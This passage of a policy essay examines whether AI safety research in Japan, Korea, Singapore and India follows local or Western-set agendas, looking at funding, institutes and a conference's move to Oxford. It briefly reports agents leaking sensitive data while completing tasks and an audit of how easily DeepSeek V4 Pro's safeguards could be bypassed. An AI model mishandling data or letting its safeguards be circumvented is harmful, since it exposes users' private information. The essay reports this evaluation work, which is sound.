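A conference that volunteers started in Tokyo moved to Oxford in 2026, and Koskinen thinks the move "cuts both ways". The conference had become good enough for Noeon Research to pitch it in Oxford, but there was not enough money in Tokyo to keep it. On the favourable reading, Japan exported an institution, which rarely happens in this field. Researchers who had never heard of AI Safety Tokyo may have learned of it in Oxford, and some might visit or collaborate.

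The conference was also partly British from the start. Araya, a Tokyo company, and Conjecture, the London company where Plueckebaum once worked, hosted its predecessor, the 2023 Japan Alignment Conference. AI Safety Tokyo took over the event and ran it for two years before it moved to a British university. The volunteers turned a one-off meeting into an annual conference, which was a real local achievement.

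The second reading is more convincing for now. Koskinen lists only an Oxford edition for 2026, and there would probably have been a Tokyo one too if the idea had simply spread. AI Safety Tokyo is no longer a host, so it has presumably lost most of its influence over the speakers and subjects. The move could still turn out well if the conference returns to Tokyo in 2027 or starts to alternate between the two cities.

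The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the conference in 2026, employed SASH's founder, published an influential report on verification, and supplied mentors for SASH's fellowship. None of this appears in a list of grants to Asia. A community can have several funders and still get many of its ideas and contacts from one foreign institution.

### South Korea's tests every six months

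South Korea has the clearest example of a local agenda, and the state created it. Every six months, Korea AISI tests the performance and safety of every foundation model in the national competition. A Korean official quoted by the Tokyo engineer thinks very few safety institutes do this on a fixed schedule.

The timetable matters because a single test shows only how a model behaves on one occasion. If the institute keeps some tests the same, it can see whether a team's models become safer as they become more capable. It also has to add new tests, since developers will learn what the old ones cover. The institute returns every six months, so a team that did badly in January knows it will have to show an improvement by July.

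No Western charity seems to have helped choose this work. Western involvement in the institute's activities is most visible at its events. The Future of Life Institute, Microsoft and Google were among the partners of the forum that the Ministry of Science and ICT hosted in July.

The programme depends heavily on the Korean government, though. The government wants these models to compete with American and Chinese ones, and it also judges whether they are safe, which may make it hard for an institute to publish a result that embarrasses a national champion. A new government could also cancel the competition, and the regular tests might end too. Korean university researchers who don't rely on foreign donors are still not free to study something the ministry dislikes.

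Korea AISI also works on questions it shares with neighbours. Korea AISI and Singapore's AISI tested AI agents on 12 realistic tasks, in areas such as customer service and office work, to see whether the agents leaked sensitive data. Agents sometimes finished a task correctly but mishandled the data along the way, which a company would miss if it only checked whether the work got done.

### Little to show in India

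No one who went through these Western programmes and still lives in India appears to lead a well-documented research agenda. Aditya Raj of AI Safety India comes closest among the people with public profiles, but Raj's known projects are mostly courses. Satvik Golechha and the IIIT Hyderabad graduate who mentors SPAR projects have both moved abroad.

Some work by local researchers may be hard to identify. An Indian researcher on a remote fellowship, for example, may publish with a mentor in California, and the paper may list only the mentor's institution. But the mentor would usually have chosen the paper's research question.

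The research with a more local focus comes from Indian academics. CeRAI's project on language models in Indian law addresses a question that researchers in Berkeley are unlikely to ask first, and it doesn't obviously stem from the fellowships. India also had some input into the 2026 Consensus, through Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab and an official from India's electronics and IT ministry, though contributing to an international list is easier than paying people in India to work on it.

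### The four tests applied

| Work | Who chose the question | Who pays | Where the researchers live | Would it survive losing one foreign funder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASH's verification programme | SASH, following Western research | Unclear; SASH has had a large Western grant | Singapore, perhaps also Britain | Doubtful |
| Neo Research's audits | Its founders, with an American test | Unclear | Apparently Singapore | Unclear |
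| Singapore AISI's testing | Government agencies and academics, with foreign institutes | The state | Singapore | Yes |
| Shiba AI Lab | Probably its members | Almost nobody | Mostly Japan | Yes, while volunteers have time |
| Korea AISI's model tests | The government | The state | South Korea | Yes |
| CeRAI's work on Indian law | Indian academics | Unclear | India | Unclear |
| Research by programme alumni in India | No clear example | No clear example | No clear example | No clear example |

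Only the two state institutes clearly pass all four tests, and neither came out of Western courses or fellowships. SASH and Neo Research are the best candidates for agendas that Western support helped to start, but both are young. Two more years of results and a list of their donors would be much better evidence than their first prototype and audit.

### What state money buys

Singapore's government has far more to spend on this work than any donor has given SASH. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which serves as the country's AISI, has a grant of S$50 million (about US$38 million) from the National Research Foundation and the government agency IMDA. The grant is more than 100 times SASH's $336,000 award and exceeds the total the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its 2025 round.

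The comparison is inexact because the grant covers more than AI safety. It began on 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, and Singapore's AISI describes the grant's purpose as research into "trust technologies", including AI safety. It also pays for work with companies, a place for businesses to experiment with sharing data, and the training of 100 researchers. Even if only 1 per cent of the grant went to AI safety, that would be more than SASH's award.

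Some of the centre's projects are close to what the volunteer community studies. NTU lists one on automated attacks that expose a model's weaknesses, another on tracing harmful content to its source, and a third on "verifiable computation in the face of malicious adversaries". The last sounds closely related to SASH's prototype. Singapore evidently has its own academics working on verification, and SASH could recruit or collaborate with them if it wanted its programme to depend less on Oxford.

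Japan also has public research money outside its AISI's large budget. Koskinen reports that this money comes through NEDO, a state agency that commissions projects, and GENIAC, a programme that subsidises computing. Companies and consortia can use both much more easily than non-profits. A group like Shiba AI Lab would need to apply with a university or company.

Philanthropic money is better suited to work that a government finds awkward. Singapore has good reasons to stay on friendly terms with both Chinese and American AI companies. Koh (2026), in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*, reports that Anthropic signed an agreement with the digital ministry in October to hold technical exchanges on evaluating the company's models. The agreement, announced at the opening of Anthropic's Singapore office, may allow better tests, but a ministry that relies on such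 access may be slow to criticise the company. An independent group can publish an unflattering audit of DeepSeek or Anthropic without causing a diplomatic problem, and can work for years on a treaty that no government has proposed.

State grants and foreign donations would work best together. A state grant could pay the salaries of people who test models in Singapore or Seoul, while a foreign donor could fund research on questions the ministry would rather avoid. At present, SASH has a foreign donor and the Digital Trust Centre has state money for salaries, but there is little public sign of money passing between them.

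### Whether countries need their own agendas

A sceptic could object that a separate national agenda is the wrong goal. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon is as dangerous to Seoul as to San Francisco. The field is small, and four countries that each start their own programme on the same problem may waste scarce researchers. The 2026 Consensus gives this argument some support. It says that coalitions are usually better placed than single countries to deal with AI risks, and points out that Boeing and Airbus share safety information although they compete for customers.

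In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo uses aircraft to make a different point, that Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus but still has to care how safely they build their planes. The two comparisons are compatible, because countries can share the science of why aircraft crash while each keeps inspectors who know its own airports and can ground a plane without asking the manufacturer.

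The same division would suit AI safety. A researcher in Bangalore who wants to understand how large models work internally may do more good by joining an existing project than by starting an Indian version, because local knowledge adds little there and the project may need computing that no Indian group can afford. The case for local work is much stronger when a failure depends on language or local circumstances. Singapore's AISI worked with Japan's on translating safety tests, and with Canada's on whether AI judges mark answers consistently in different languages. The Singapore institute's 2026 challenge, with participants from 14 countries, found that AI applications protected private data inconsistently and that their safeguards were inadequate across languages, a result that developers in California can use too.

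Duplication can also be useful. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro as well, and both it and Neo Research looked at cyber abilities. But CAISI mostly compared the model's performance and cost with those of American models, whereas Neo Research examined how the model behaved under test and how easily a user could get round its safeguards. Where their work overlapped, the second result was useful because a Chinese company can dismiss an American government's criticism as self-interested, but would find it harder to dismiss a similar finding from Singapore. CAISI evidently knew that people might suspect it of choosing unflattering tests, because it stressed that it had fixed its list in advance.

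The objection is therefore right that a local agenda need not be distinct, but wrong that it doesn't matter whether local researchers choose it. It is fine for Japanese researchers to decide that the most important problem is one Anthropic already studies. The danger is that they never get to decide, because every mentor and funder they can reach has already chosen a problem for them. With about 60 unpaid or barely paid researchers, Japan cannot cover the whole field, so it has all the more reason to choose carefully what to work on.
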